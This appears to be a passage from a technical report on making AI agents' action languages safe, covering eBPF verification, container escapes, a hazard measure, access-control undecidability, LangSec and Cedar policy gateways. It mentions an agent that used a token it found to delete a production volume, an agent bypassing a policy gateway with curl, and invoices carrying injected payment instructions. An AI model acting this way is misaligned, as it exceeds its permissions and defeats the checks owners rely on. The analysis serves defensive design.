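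Publicised incidents are not a representative sample. Journalists prefer dramatic losses, companies have reasons to keep quiet about embarrassing ones, and correct deletions go unreported. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page lists the PocketOS deletion as incident 1469, drawing on three reports of it. Collections like this are enough to establish that one command can cause a disaster, but not how common such disasters are or what share of them involve loops.

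### eBPF, a language with a termination check

Linux provides a much longer record of what happens when engineers take termination seriously. A faulty program running inside its kernel, the core of the operating system, can crash or freeze the whole machine because the kernel has full control of it. Companies still want to run their own code there because it is a fast place to filter network traffic, measure performance or watch for attacks. Since 2014, eBPF has let them load small programs into the kernel after an automatic check.

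The kernel's *verifier* checks each program before it first runs. It follows the program's possible paths and tracks what each stored value may be, such as a plain number or the address of a memory block of known size. It rejects the program if some path might read memory outside the permitted blocks, fail to release a lock, or use too much of the kernel's limited working memory. To make sure that programs stop, it looks for jumps back to earlier code and limits how many instructions it examines.

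An eBPF program can do little by itself, so it calls *helpers*, ordinary kernel functions that look up data, send signals or change network packets. In this report's terms, helpers are eBPF's primitives. The verifier checks the arguments that a program passes to a helper, but not the helper's own code.

Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel extension verification is untenable*, call helpers "escape hatches" and argue that a verified program can use them to break every guarantee the verifier makes. They counted 249 helpers in Linux 5.18 and traced which other kernel functions each one could call. One that returns the current process's ID calls none. A third of the helpers can call more than 500 functions, and the one with the most, which gives programs access to part of the eBPF system, can call 4,845. The kernel's developers had been adding about 50 helpers every two years. Of the 40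 security-related bugs that the researchers found in the records for 2021 and 2022, 22 were in the verifier and 18 in helpers, so even a perfect verifier would have left nearly half of them.

They backed the argument with two demonstrations, one of which concerned termination. A helper called `bpf_loop` runs a given function a chosen number of times, and a program can nest such calls. The researchers wrote a program that passed the verifier and then ran for 800 seconds while holding a lock that other parts of the kernel wait for. They stopped it at that point because the kernel had already begun to stall. They calculated that a program with deeper nesting could run for millions of years. The arithmetic is the same as for the nested invoice loops. Four nested loops of a million rounds each run the innermost step 10^24 times, which takes about 32 million years at a billion steps per second.

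In the other demonstration, a verified program crashed the kernel. The verifier is supposed to stop programs from following invalid memory addresses, but it missed one inside a helper's argument because it did not check the argument deeply enough, and the helper followed that address. Kernel developers later treated this as a security flaw because an attacker could have used it to read the kernel's memory.

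Both demonstrations exploited helpers whose behavior broke the verifier's guarantees. A more basic problem remains even when every part works as intended. He, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Cross Container Attacks*, examined containers, the isolated environments in which cloud companies run many customers' programs on one machine. Containers often share a kernel, and some helpers, meant for monitoring and debugging, apply to every process on that kernel, whichever container it belongs to. Through these helpers, a verified program could read or alter other processes' memory, or kill the processes, without needing a bug in the kernel.

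He and colleagues then looked at 11 online programming platforms, where users run their own code in a container. Five allowed eBPF, and the researchers broke out of the container on all five, as well as on Google's Cloud Shell. Two of the five ran different users' containers on a shared kernel, so an attacker could have reached other people's data. For those two, the researchers informed the operators and used test environments. The attacks worked even though eBPF programs are proven to stop, but they need privileges that most containers lack. A little more than 2.5% of the containers in Docker Hub, a large public collection, had them.

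### The case for the verifier

Jia, Sahu and colleagues see the restrictions as part of the problem. Because the checked language can express so little, developers ask for more helpers, and the unchecked part of the system grows. They cite a preliminary finding that 16 helpers exist only to make up for the language's limits, including `bpf_loop` and a function that turns text into a number. Designers of action languages face the same temptation. The invoice language cannot add, so someone who wants a total will sooner or later give it a new primitive, and the termination guarantee does not cover the code behind that primitive.

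Two years later, some of the same researchers built the alternative they had proposed. *Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) lets developers write kernel programs in a restricted form of Rust, a general-purpose language whose compiler rules out most memory errors. Rex has no verifier, and it omits helpers such as `bpf_loop` because Rust already has loops. The language allows programs to loop forever, but a timer interrupts any that run too long, and the system then releases their locks and memory. In a test with a program that speeds up a widely used data cache, Rex handled 1.98 million requests per second and eBPF handled 1.92 million.

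Termination in Rex still depends on the helpers, the primitives through which programs act on the kernel. If time runs out while a helper is running, the system waits for it to return before stopping the program, because interrupting it might leave the kernel's data inconsistent. Rex replaces the termination proof with a time limit but keeps the helpers, so the range of possible effects stays largely the same.

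The *Rex* paper also explains that eBPF's verifier is now meant to catch mistakes that would crash or hang the kernel, and that only a trusted administrator should load eBPF programs, each with a known purpose. Linux used to let users without administrator rights load some eBPF programs, but the kernel and the major distributions have moved away from this, partly because a verifier can hardly block every deliberate attack. Given that aim, the container attacks are a failure of permissions rather than of the verifier. The verifier is also smaller than the Rust compiler, which Rex users have to trust instead, and the paper accepts that eBPF remains suitable for small, simple programs.

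The BPF verifier can also miss mistakes that arise when programs interact. Chintamaneni, Somaraju and Williams (2024), in *Unsafe kernel extension composition via BPF program nesting*, point out that it checks each program separately. Programs can interact through helper functions, so two that are safe individually may together use more working memory than the kernel has set aside.

A better defence is that restricted programs are easier to check for other properties. In *KrakenGuard*, Patel, Buhl-Nielsen and colleagues (2026) agree that the verifier can't control what programs do with their helpers, and that Linux's permissions for eBPF remain close to all or nothing. Their tool runs before the verifier and checks every path through a program against a policy that lists the helpers the program may call and the data it may touch. This usually takes less than 30 seconds. The check is feasible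 because eBPF's restrictions, though they don't make helpers safe, already force developers to write programs that software can analyse completely.

### What makes a primitive powerful

`volumeDelete` and the helpers that access other processes are single calls that finish quickly. Like other dangerous primitives, they are dangerous for reasons that have little to do with computation.

Irreversibility matters most in the PocketOS case. Railway's 48-hour delay reduced the harm from catastrophic to minor without changing the command's name, its argument or the access it required. In the invoice language, `list_invoices()` leaves nothing to undo. A payment may be recoverable if the recipient cooperates, but an email cannot be taken back once someone has read it.

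The amount that one call can affect is just as important. Suppose the designers of the invoice assistant add `delete_invoice(id)`. A program has to call it 90 times to delete 90 invoices, so a limit of ten calls per run would protect 80 of them. If the designers add `delete_invoices(customer)` instead, one call may delete all 90. The loop is now in the code behind the primitive, which neither the termination proof nor a meter on the program's steps covers. A large number in an argument can have the same effect. A program can send away €90,000 through 90 payments of €1,000 or through a single call to `pay` for the full amount.

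Some primitives destroy the means of recovery or let the agent do more than it could before. Deleting a PocketOS volume removed both the data and its backups. Even reading a file can extend an agent's power, which is how this agent obtained its authority over Railway. There was a similar progression in the clouds that He and colleagues tested. An attacker who had escaped a container could use the accounts of management software on the same machine to reach other machines and, in Alibaba's Kubernetes service, the whole cluster. The danger of a primitive therefore depends on what else the agent can call, since reading a token, for example, is of no use to an agent that can't send it anywhere.

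### One command that runs text

The most powerful primitives pass text to another interpreter. Suppose the invoice language gains one command, `run(text)`, which passes the text to a shell and returns whatever the shell prints. This command adds no loop to the language, so the proof from the first section still holds, and every program finishes if every primitive returns.

For any shell script *s*, the one-line program `run("s")`, with the script in place of *s*, is valid in the extended language and has every effect that *s* would have. So the total language can do whatever the shell can do with its permissions. It doesn't need a way to build text, since the model that writes the program can write the script in full. `run` also restores the computing power that the designers had removed, because the script can carry out any calculation and print the answer.

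It also empties the termination guarantee. The following line is a complete program:

```
run("while true; do date; done")
```

The shell prints the time repeatedly and never returns, so the condition that every primitive returns is not met. Developers can make the program end by adding a time limit to `run`, but the limit won't undo what the script has already done, and the script can start other programs that keep running after it ends. A checker that examines the invoice program will find one call with one text argument. Determining more would require analysing the shell script, and no checker can do that reliably in every case for a Turing-complete language.

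Some designers add this command openly, as with the `code_exec` tool in OpenAI's guide. Other versions are harder to notice. A command that writes files to a folder becomes a form of `run` if another program executes whatever appears there. A helper that alters another process's memory can change what that process does next, and He and colleagues used this to make unverified programs carry out commands on behalf of a verified one. Railway's server is also an interpreter, and the agent sent it a short GraphQL program.

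The damage that passing on text can do depends on which interpreter receives the text and what that interpreter is allowed to do. The `q-llm` step in SPA, for instance, sends text only to the quarantined language model. Even if a malicious email takes over that model, the model can only return a misleading value, though this may still cause harm if a later step relies on it. The risk is less certain for `send_email(to, text)` in the original invoice language, because it depends on who receives the email. The command only delivers a message if the recipient is a person, but if the recipient is another AI agent that has shell access and follows instructions in its mail, the email can make that agent run shell commands, much as `run(text)` would.

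## Can a language's hazard be read off the Chomsky hierarchy?

Adding `run(text)` to the invoice language barely changes its grammar, but it lets programs do anything a shell can. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks languages by how hard they are to recognise, so it doesn't capture this difference. Still, the idea that languages lower in the hierarchy are safer has a serious basis in security research.

In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) advise engineers to keep message formats as low in the hierarchy as the task allows. A program that receives a message must first decide whether it is valid. For some languages at the top level, no machine can always decide this in finite time, so a malicious message could keep the receiver running forever or make it perform arbitrary computation.

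This advice is about reading messages safely, but a receiver can correctly read a command that is harmful. Sassaman and colleagues discuss one such case, SQL injection, in which an attacker slips a query to a database through another application. The query is valid for the database but isn't part of the work the database does for that application. Their remedy is to make the database accept only the queries the application needs. This makes the language smaller, but not necessarily lower in the Chomsky hierarchy.

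### Two counterexamples

Few languages are simpler than one whose only sentence is `delete everything`. The sentence has 17 characters, so a finite-state machine can recognise it with a chain of 18 states, plus one to reject anything else. The language's one program has no loop, calculates nothing and always finishes, but it erases the disk.

At the other extreme is a version of Python with no operations that touch files, the network, the screen or the clock. A program receives its input at the start and returns a value at the end, and the interpreter stops it after a billion steps. The language can express any computation, and within the limit its programs can factor numbers or play chess, but they leave the disk unchanged. matklad points out that exposing no general input or output makes a language both pure and secure, and that people who praise a language for not being Turing-complete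 usually want properties like these.

Strictly speaking, the step limit makes the second language less than Turing-complete. Without the limit, a program could occupy a processor forever but still could not delete a file. A more serious objection is that the returned value may be text that a shell executes, in which case the program has effects. The example works only if the receiver treats the value as data. The receiver may also be a person. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) compares someone who acts on a chatbot's advice to an interpreter that runs a program it receives as data.

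### A measure of hazard

To compare languages by the harm they allow, let

```
H(L, s) = max over p in L of h(p(s))
```

Here L is the set of programs that a writer may submit, s is the state of the world at the start, and p(s) is the state after program p has run. The function h gives each state a number for how bad it is. If p never finishes, p(s) stands for the worst state it passes through. (If L is infinite and no program is the worst, "max" means the least upper bound.)

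Suppose h counts the euros paid to people the company does not owe. With €5 million in the account and no limit on `pay`, the hazard of the invoice language is 5 million, because one program can send all the money to a stranger. With an empty account, the hazard is zero. Similarly, `delete everything` has zero hazard on an empty disk. A language's hazard therefore depends on the situation in which its programs run.

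H measures the worst case, so it doesn't depend on how likely each program is. A language with one ruinous program among billions of useful ones gets the same score as a language that contains only the ruinous one. The worst case is the right measure if an attacker may steer the model, or if nobody can predict what it will write. For everyday losses, an average over the programs a model writes would be more informative, but it would depend on the model and the task.

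Adding a primitive cannot lower H as long as the old programs keep their meaning, because H is a maximum over programs and the new language still contains all the old ones. This holds even for a primitive added for safety, such as `undo_payment`, because the worst of the old programs does not call it. The new command may still be worth having, since a model could use it to reverse a mistake. To lower H, designers have to remove programs or change what an existing primitive does, as Railway did when it delayed deletions.

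Primitives can be more hazardous together than the sum of their separate hazards. For example, reading a secret file does little harm until the program can also send messages.

### Judging a program by its runs

That combination is the standard example in Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). Schneider represents a program by the set of its possible executions, each a sequence of steps, and defines a security policy as a yes-or-no test on such a set. He finds that a monitor that only watches a program run and stops it before a violation can enforce a policy only if the policy tests each execution separately and every violation shows up after finitely many steps.

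"Send no message after reading a file" meets both conditions, and a monitor with two states can enforce it. In the first state, the program may send messages or read a file. The first file read moves the monitor to the second state, where it stops the program if the program tries to send a message.

Deletions and payments fit this pattern because each happens after finitely many calls. Once a payment is made, the money is gone whether or not the program later finishes. Schneider also describes two kinds of policy that do not fit. One forbids programs from denying others a resource forever. No finite stretch of a run violates this policy, since the program might release the resource at the next step. A termination guarantee does address this kind of harm.

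The other concerns information flow. Whether a run reveals a secret depends on what the program would have done if the secret had been different. Suppose a program emails "Good morning" if the company is solvent and "Hello" if it is not. Each trace looks harmless on its own, but a recipient who knows the program can tell whether the company is solvent.

### Why loops add no new outcomes

The following argument is not from a published source, but it uses only the definitions above. It compares two languages with the same primitives. In the *list language*, a program is a finite list of calls with their arguments written out. The *full language* also has loops, functions and arithmetic, and may be Turing-complete. Every program in the list language is also valid in the full language. The claim is that both languages have the same H for every starting state s.

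1. Run any program of the full language from s and pause it at any moment. It has made finitely many calls so far.
2. Write down those calls in order, with the arguments they actually had. The result is the trace up to the pause, and it is also a program in the list language.
3. Run this list from s. The first call has the same arguments and meets the same state as before, so it has the same effect. The second call then also meets the same state as before, and so on to the end. The calculations between the calls had no effects, so leaving them out changes nothing.
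4. The list therefore leaves the world exactly as the original program had left it at the pause. No program in the full language can reach a state that is out of reach for the list language, so its H cannot be higher. It cannot be lower either, because the full language contains every list.

Suppose the company has two open invoices, €1,200 from Ash Ltd and €300 from Birch Ltd. The looping invoice program from the first section then produces this trace:

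```
list_invoices()
pay("Ash Ltd", 1200)
pay("Birch Ltd", 300)
send_email("accounts@example.com", "All invoices paid.")
```

These four lines, run as a program, move the same €1,500 and send the same email. Nothing uses the first line's result any more, but the call belongs in the list because it may leave a log entry.

A program that terminates can do the same harm as one that runs forever. An endless program that repeatedly pays a thief €1,000 empties a €5 million account after 5,000 payments, and so does a list of 5,000 payment instructions that then stops.

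When the arguments are plain text and numbers, a finite-state machine can recognise every valid list, so the list language belongs to the lowest level of the Chomsky hierarchy. It is still just as hazardous as a Turing-complete language with the same primitives.

### What the argument assumes

The list fits one known starting state. If a third invoice arrives overnight, only the loop pays it. If a colleague has already paid Ash Ltd, the list pays it again. A writer who does not know the state can sometimes cover every possibility. A list of 10,000 calls to an `unlock(code)` command is enough to guess a four-digit code, but trying every 56-bit key this way would take about 72 quadrillion lines. With branches, a program can also pay the first invoice if there is one, then the second if there is one, and so on up to any number the writer chooses, without a loop.

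The argument also requires deterministic primitives: the same call in the same state must always have the same effect. If the bank's server rejects half of all payments at random, a loop can try until one payment succeeds and then stop, whereas a list must fix the number of attempts in advance. A list of ten attempts fails completely only once in 1,024 runs, but on average five payments succeed, so the payee usually gets too much. Extra attempts would not matter if the goal were to delete a file. With random primitives, a list can still reach every state that the loop can reach, given the same random outcomes, but the probabilities differ. Timing causes a similar problem. If a transfer has a different effect after midnight, a program that can pass the time by counting has an advantage over a list, unless the language has a command for waiting.

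The language must also allow programs of any length. A three-line program can produce a trace of millions of calls, and a length limit would exclude the equivalent list of calls.

Finally, the writer needs the right information. The list contains the name "Ash Ltd" and the amount 1200, so a writer who has never seen the invoices could produce it only by luck. The list still exists mathematically, so H does not change, but H then overstates what that writer could do on purpose. The PocketOS deletion, for example, required the identifier of a particular volume, which an agent could hardly have guessed.

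An agent that makes one call at a time usually does see the data. As *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains, the system appends each call's result to the model's context before the model chooses the next call, so nobody fixes the sequence in advance. The invoice assistant would call `list_invoices()`, read the two entries and then write two payments. The model takes the place of the loop, and according to a proof in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026), an agent with a memory and simple tools can carry out any computation this way.

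When a model writes a whole program in advance, the program can act on data that the model never sees. *Quasar* (2025), which proposes a language for such programs, notes that loops can automate repeated calls without every result passing through the model's context.

### What loops do add

The length assumption matters most in practice, and a numerical example shows how much. Suppose the invoice assistant's programs may have at most 20 lines, and each payment may be at most €1,000. The account holds €5 million, and there are 90 open invoices. A program without loops can make at most 20 payments, so its hazard is €20,000. With loops, three lines are enough to empty the account:

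```
for each a in list_invoices():
    for each b in list_invoices():
        pay("Mallory", 1000)
```

The program attempts 8,100 payments, and the money runs out after 5,000. Loops have raised the hazard by a factor of 250, but only because both limits were in force:

| Limits in force | Hazard without loops | Hazard with loops |
|---|---|---|
| 20 lines and €1,000 per payment | €20,000 | €5 million |
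| 20 lines only | €5 million (one large payment) | €5 million |
| €1,000 per payment only | €5 million (a list of 5,000 lines) | €5 million |

The limits must also apply to all programs combined. If the assistant can submit any number of programs, 250 programs with 20 payments each will empty the account, even if none of them contains a loop.

Even without a formal limit, a model may leave calls out of a very long list, as happened in the tests by Patel, Sen and colleagues. A loop therefore makes it easier to produce many effects, whether deliberately or by mistake.

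Reacting to unseen data can make an agent either safer or less safe. A loop that pays every open invoice will pay a fraudulent one, whereas a model that pays them one by one has each invoice in its context and might notice something odd. But *Bounded Agents* warns that the context includes untrusted material such as retrieved documents. A fraudulent invoice may contain instructions to pay more, which cannot influence a model that never reads them.

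Loops also let one approval cover many effects. A person who approves the three-line program above has agreed to 8,100 payments, perhaps without noticing. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that a confirmation request describe the actual effect, such as which email will go to which recipients with which attachment, instead of just asking "continue?". A list of calls already describes its effects, although few people would read 5,000 lines with care. A loop's effects may depend on data that the system has yet to fetch. To describe what a program that pays each open invoice would do, the system would have to fetch the invoices first and show the person the resulting payments.

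### Loop-free commands that nobody can fully predict

Removing loops does not make H easy to calculate either. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved this for a simple model of computer permissions. The model consists of a table, the *access matrix*, with a row for each subject (such as a running program) and a column for each object (a file or another subject). Each cell contains the rights that the subject has to the object, such as "own" or "read". Commands change the table. With this one, the owner of a file lets someone else read it:

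```
command CONFER_read(owner, friend, file)
    if own in (owner, file)
    then enter read into (friend, file)
```

Every command carries out a fixed sequence of operations, in some cases after testing whether certain rights are present. The operations can enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or an object. Harrison and colleagues left out loops and procedure calls to keep unrestricted computing power out of the model.

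In one example from Harrison and colleagues, Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and gives Joe the right to execute the first and read the second. Before giving Joe these rights, Sam might want to know how far they could spread. The *safety problem* is to determine whether any sequence of commands can enter a given right into a cell that did not contain it before. They call such an event a leak, even when it is harmless, and suggest removing trusted subjects from the table before posing the problem.

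They proved that no algorithm can solve this problem for every set of commands and every starting table. The proof makes the table imitate a Turing machine:

- Each cell of the machine's tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which fixes their order.
- A subject's rights to itself include the symbol in its cell. The subject at the reading head has one more right, which represents the machine's current state.
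- Each of the machine's rules becomes a command. Take the rule "in state *q*, if the symbol is X, write Y, move left and go to state *p*". The command checks that one subject owns another and that the second has the rights *q* and X. It then deletes those two rights, gives Y to the second subject and gives *p* to the first.
- If the head moves past the last cell, a command creates a new subject.

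At most one command can apply at any time, so the table follows the machine step by step. The right that represents the machine's final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it will. The commands contain no repetition, but the subjects can always issue another command.

The theorem has a direct meaning for H. Let L be the set of all finite lists of such commands, and let h be 1 if the right is now in a cell that lacked it at the start, and 0 otherwise. Anyone can check a single list by running it. But L contains infinitely many lists, and no algorithm can work out for every set of commands whether the maximum is 0 or 1. (The original definition of a leak also counts a right that a subject loses and then regains. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, show that both versions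 of the problem are undecidable.)

The problem becomes decidable if each command may perform only one operation. A command can then create a subject but cannot give it any rights in the same step, so all new subjects start out alike and creating more than one doesn't help. Harrison and colleagues showed that if a leak is possible, some sequence of at most *g*(*S* + 1)(*O* + 1) + 1 commands will produce it, where *g* is the number of rights and *S* and *O* are the numbers of subjects and objects at the start. For four rights, two subjects and four objects (subjects count as objects too), the limit is 4 × 3 × 5 + 1 = 61 commands. An algorithm can therefore decide whether a leak is possible by trying every sequence up to the limit.

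Tripunitara and Li found that this proof wrongly ignores commands that delete something. If a subject already has the right, the shortest leak may consist of deleting that right and entering it again. Their corrected proof raises the limit in the example to 116, and the problem remains decidable.

Harrison and colleagues considered this special case too restricted to be of practical use, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. They also examined systems that cannot create anything. The table then has finitely many possible contents, so the problem is decidable, but it is PSPACE-complete. It can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, but every known algorithm may take exponential time. A table with two rows, four columns and four rights already has 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible contents. Forbidding deletion instead does not make the problem decidable,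 according to Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*.

Franco and Gershenson prove a similar result for AI agents that repeatedly request a program, receive its output and choose the next request. No algorithm can decide for every such agent and input whether the agent will ever request a dangerous program, even if every program it requests is certain to finish. An agent can make a harmless request in each round and use the growing length of its context as a counter. In round *k* it simulates some other program for *k* steps, and it makes the dangerous request only if the simulated program halts. Predicting whether it will make that request would solve the halting problem. If the context, the values in it and the running time of each requested program have fixed limits, the question becomes decidable, but it can still be PSPACE-complete.

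Designers can still analyse a particular system despite these results. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* recounts that in 1976, the same year as the undecidability proof, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system whose security an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size. Harrison and colleagues draw a comparison with programming languages. No algorithm can tell for every context-free grammar whether some sentence has two readings, but a standard test can rule this out for the kind of grammar most programming languages have.

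## What does limiting computational power still buy?

Compiler writers who use a restricted kind of grammar can test it for ambiguity automatically. Other restrictions also limit what people can express but let software determine more about what they write. So even if a weak action language can be as destructive as a strong one, its programs may be easier to check before they run.

### Computational power as a privilege

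The most developed argument for weak languages is *language-theoretic security* (LangSec), which Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson, Sergey Bratus, Michael Locasto and Anna Shubina set out in 2011. It starts from how attackers exploit software. An attacker sends an unusual input that makes the code reading it carry out a computation its programmers never intended, so the input is in effect a program that the faulty code runs.

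Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the access it needs. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues extend this principle with the claim that "computational power is privilege". Their first principle is therefore to keep input languages low in the Chomsky hierarchy. The parser (the code that recognises valid inputs) should also have no more power than its language needs. Fixed-length packets need only a finite-state machine, and they recommend JSON for nested data. The parser can then accept or reject the whole input before the rest of the program uses it.

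They warned that popular formats were gaining computational power. SQL became Turing-complete when it added recursive queries, and so did HTML5 when combined with the styling language CSS.

The second principle is that two software components that exchange messages must interpret them identically. Sassaman and colleagues give an example involving the certificates that browsers use to confirm a website's identity. One certificate listed four names: the attacker's own site, two banks, and a wildcard that matches any site. The software library OpenSSL returned only the first name, while Internet Explorer accepted the certificate for both banks and Firefox accepted it for every site. Someone who checked the certificate request with OpenSSL could therefore approve a certificate for the attacker's site that also worked for a bank.

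Both principles rest on results about which questions an algorithm can always answer. Sassaman and colleagues review these results in their longer technical report. In the table, "deterministic context-free" refers to languages that a machine with one stack can recognize without ever having more than one possible next move.

| Class of language | Is this message valid? | Do two grammars describe the same language? | Does one language include the other? |
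|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Decidable | Decidable | Decidable |
| Deterministic context-free | Decidable | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Context-free in general | Decidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Context-sensitive | Decidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Recursively enumerable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The first principle rules out the bottom row. The second is stricter, because no general test can confirm that two parsers accept the same messages when the language is more complex than deterministic context-free. Many existing formats fail the second principle. Sassaman and colleagues point out that most network protocols contain length fields, in which one part of a message determines the structure of another, and they class such formats as at least context-sensitive.

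An action language faces the same problem whenever one program checks a command and another executes it. Suppose the invoice assistant sends this JSON:

```
{"payee": "Ash Ltd", "amount": 12, "amount": 1200}
```

JSON's grammar allows an object to repeat a name, and parsers differ in which value they keep. If a payment command lists the amount first as €12 and then as €1,200, a checker that keeps the first value would approve a payment of €12, and a bank server that keeps the last would pay €1,200. Both parsers accept the same messages, so comparing their grammars would not reveal the difference. The designer has to forbid repeated names or have the checker pass on its own parsed version of the command.

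LangSec addresses input handling, and Sassaman and colleagues acknowledge that insecurity has other causes. Their method would not have protected PocketOS, because Railway's server parsed the deletion request correctly.

### Rice's theorem

Checking what a program will do is harder than checking whether a message is valid. The general obstacle is *Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. It states that no algorithm can decide, for every program in a Turing-complete language, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of its behaviour, meaning one that some programs have and others lack.

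A short argument shows this for the property "deletes the invoices". Take any program M that deletes nothing itself, and build a longer one from it:

```
run M
delete("invoices")
```

The new program reaches the deletion on its second line only if M halts. A checker that could always predict the deletion could therefore be used to tell whether M halts, which no program can do for every M. matklad proves the full theorem the same way, replacing the deletion with any other behaviour.

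Some language designers conclude that they should give up Turing-completeness. *Programming languages shouldn't and needn't be Turing complete*, a 2020 conference talk, argues that Turing-completeness has a serious drawback because, by Rice's theorem, it limits the tools that help programmers find mistakes. The talk also argues that application programmers could in principle solve all their problems without Turing-completeness.

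In a total language the proof above fails, because M always finishes and the deletion always happens. Matos (2016) notes in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* that Rice's theorem, as usually stated, is false for the primitive recursive functions. For example, "returns 0 when the input is 0" is a semantic property that some of these functions have and others lack, and a checker can decide it by running the function on 0.

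### A terminating program that no checker can predict

Totality removes that proof but not the underlying difficulty. Franco and Gershenson's example was an agent that ran a longer simulation in each round, and a single terminating program can use the same trick. Suppose designers give the invoice language arithmetic and functions, but keep the rule that every loop has a fixed count. A program in this language can imitate a Turing machine M one step at a time, using the function `step` from the earlier proof about counted loops:

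```
config = start
repeat n times:
    config = step(config)
if halted(config):
    delete("invoices")
```

The program receives the number `n` as input, perhaps as the number of open invoices. It runs its loop `n` times and stops, so it terminates for every input. If M halts after five million steps, the program deletes the invoices whenever `n` is at least five million and deletes nothing otherwise. If M never halts, the program is harmless for every input.

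Predicting whether some input triggers the deletion would again solve the halting problem, even though every program in question is certain to finish. A checker that tried 0, 1, 2 and so on would eventually find a dangerous input if one existed, but would otherwise search forever.

The question becomes decidable if `n` has a maximum, but the search may still take too long to be practical. A 64-bit number has 2^64 possible values, and testing all of them at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

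*A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (2015) recalls a theorem that describes how little the guarantee adds. Suppose a checker receives the text of a program, along with a promise that the program finishes on every input. The properties of its results that the checker can always decide are exactly those it could decide without seeing the text, by running the program on inputs of its choice. Totality makes each test finish, but the program's text provides no general shortcut around testing. (This holds for terminating programs as a whole. Narrower classes, such as the primitive recursive functions, need a separate analysis, which the paper provides.)

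Limiting computational power makes *closed* programs easy to check. A closed program contains all its data, so no outside input can change what it does. Software can run it with each primitive replaced by a stand-in that only records the call. The trace shows exactly which calls the real run would make. In a total language this trial run always ends, although for some Dhall functions it would take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

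Metering provides nearly the same benefit for Python. The system rehearses a closed program for up to, say, a million steps, rejects it if it hasn't finished, and otherwise gets an exact answer. Neither method covers the original invoice program for all possible invoices, because its payments depend on an external list.

Designers who want answers about every input therefore have to remove more than endless loops. The original invoice language, for example, has no arithmetic or conditions, so a checker can determine from the text that a `pay` line inside a loop over the invoices runs whenever the list contains at least one invoice. Another option is a cautious checker that rejects any program it cannot prove safe, as the eBPF verifier does. This can work for any language, but the more a language can express, the more harmless programs the checker is likely to reject.

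### Cedar, a language weak enough to analyse

Amazon Web Services (AWS) chose heavy restrictions for Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe its design. A rule, or policy, either permits or forbids requests, and each request names a principal (whoever is asking), an action and a resource. Two rules for the invoice assistant might look like this:

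```
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.amount <= 1000 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.payee == "Mallory" };
```

Cedar allows a request only if some `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does. Rules have no side effects or general loops, so evaluation always ends, and the order of the rules doesn't matter. Evaluating most rules takes time proportional to their size, though comparing sets can take quadratic time.

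These restrictions let software answer questions about all possible requests. Suppose an administrator rewrites a set of rules and wants to know whether the new set allows exactly the same requests as the old one. Testing can cover only some requests. Cedar's *symbolic compiler* instead translates both sets into logical formulas. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then looks for a request that one set allows and the other denies.

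Cutler and colleagues illustrate this with a to-do list application. One rule lets every user create lists and view their own, while another forbids interns from creating any. Someone replaces both with a single rule that excludes interns. The solver finds a counterexample in which an intern named Aaron can view his own lists under the old rules but not under the new one.

The translation is *sound*, meaning that the solver misses no real difference, and *complete*, meaning that it raises no false alarms. It is also *decidable*, meaning that an algorithm exists that always reaches an answer. Achieving all three took some care. For example, Cedar lets teams belong to other teams, but never in a circle. If the solver isn't given this rule, it might report a "counterexample" in which two teams belong to each other. But stating the rule for all teams would require formulas that begin with "for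 every team", and these make the problem undecidable.

The designers solved this by relying on Cedar's lack of loops. A Cedar condition can refer to only finitely many users, teams and resources, so the compiler can collect every expression that refers to them from the text and state the rule for those alone. This would not work with general loops, because a loop could follow links from team to team, and the text would not fix how many.

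Translating and solving took about 75 milliseconds on average in tests on three sample applications. Cutler and colleagues compare Cedar with Rego, a more expressive policy language based on the query language Datalog. Plain Datalog programs also always terminate, but no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of them. Cedar's exact analysis therefore depends on much tighter restrictions than guaranteed termination.

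### Cedar as a gate for agents

AWS now uses Cedar to control what AI agents do. It announced a preview of the feature in December 2025 (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*) and made it generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*). A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call against the Cedar rules and blocks any call that no rule permits.

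AWS explains its choice of Cedar in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*. Administrators can describe a rule in plain English and let a language model write the Cedar version. Software then checks the draft for mistakes that people easily overlook. One faulty rule permits refunds only to customers whose tier is both "Gold" and "Platinum", which no customer can satisfy. Another permits a discount if the order contains at least 100 items or fewer than 100, which is true of every order.

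The analysis can also reveal when an edit does the opposite of what it appears to do. In AWS's example, a rule grants bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items unless they include limited-edition products. An administrator adds a condition so that the exception applies only to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the longer rule looks stricter. Cedar's analysis reports that the new rules are more permissive.

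In this arrangement, people write the rules in the weak language, while the agent can act in Python or any other language as long as its calls pass through the gateway. An agent with a shell and a stolen token could bypass the gateway, and the PocketOS agent sent its request directly with `curl`.

Cedar also evaluates each request without any record of earlier ones. The rule that limits each payment to €1,000 would allow 5,000 payments of that size in a row, enough to empty the €5 million account from the earlier example. To prevent this, the surrounding application would have to keep a running total and supply it with every request.

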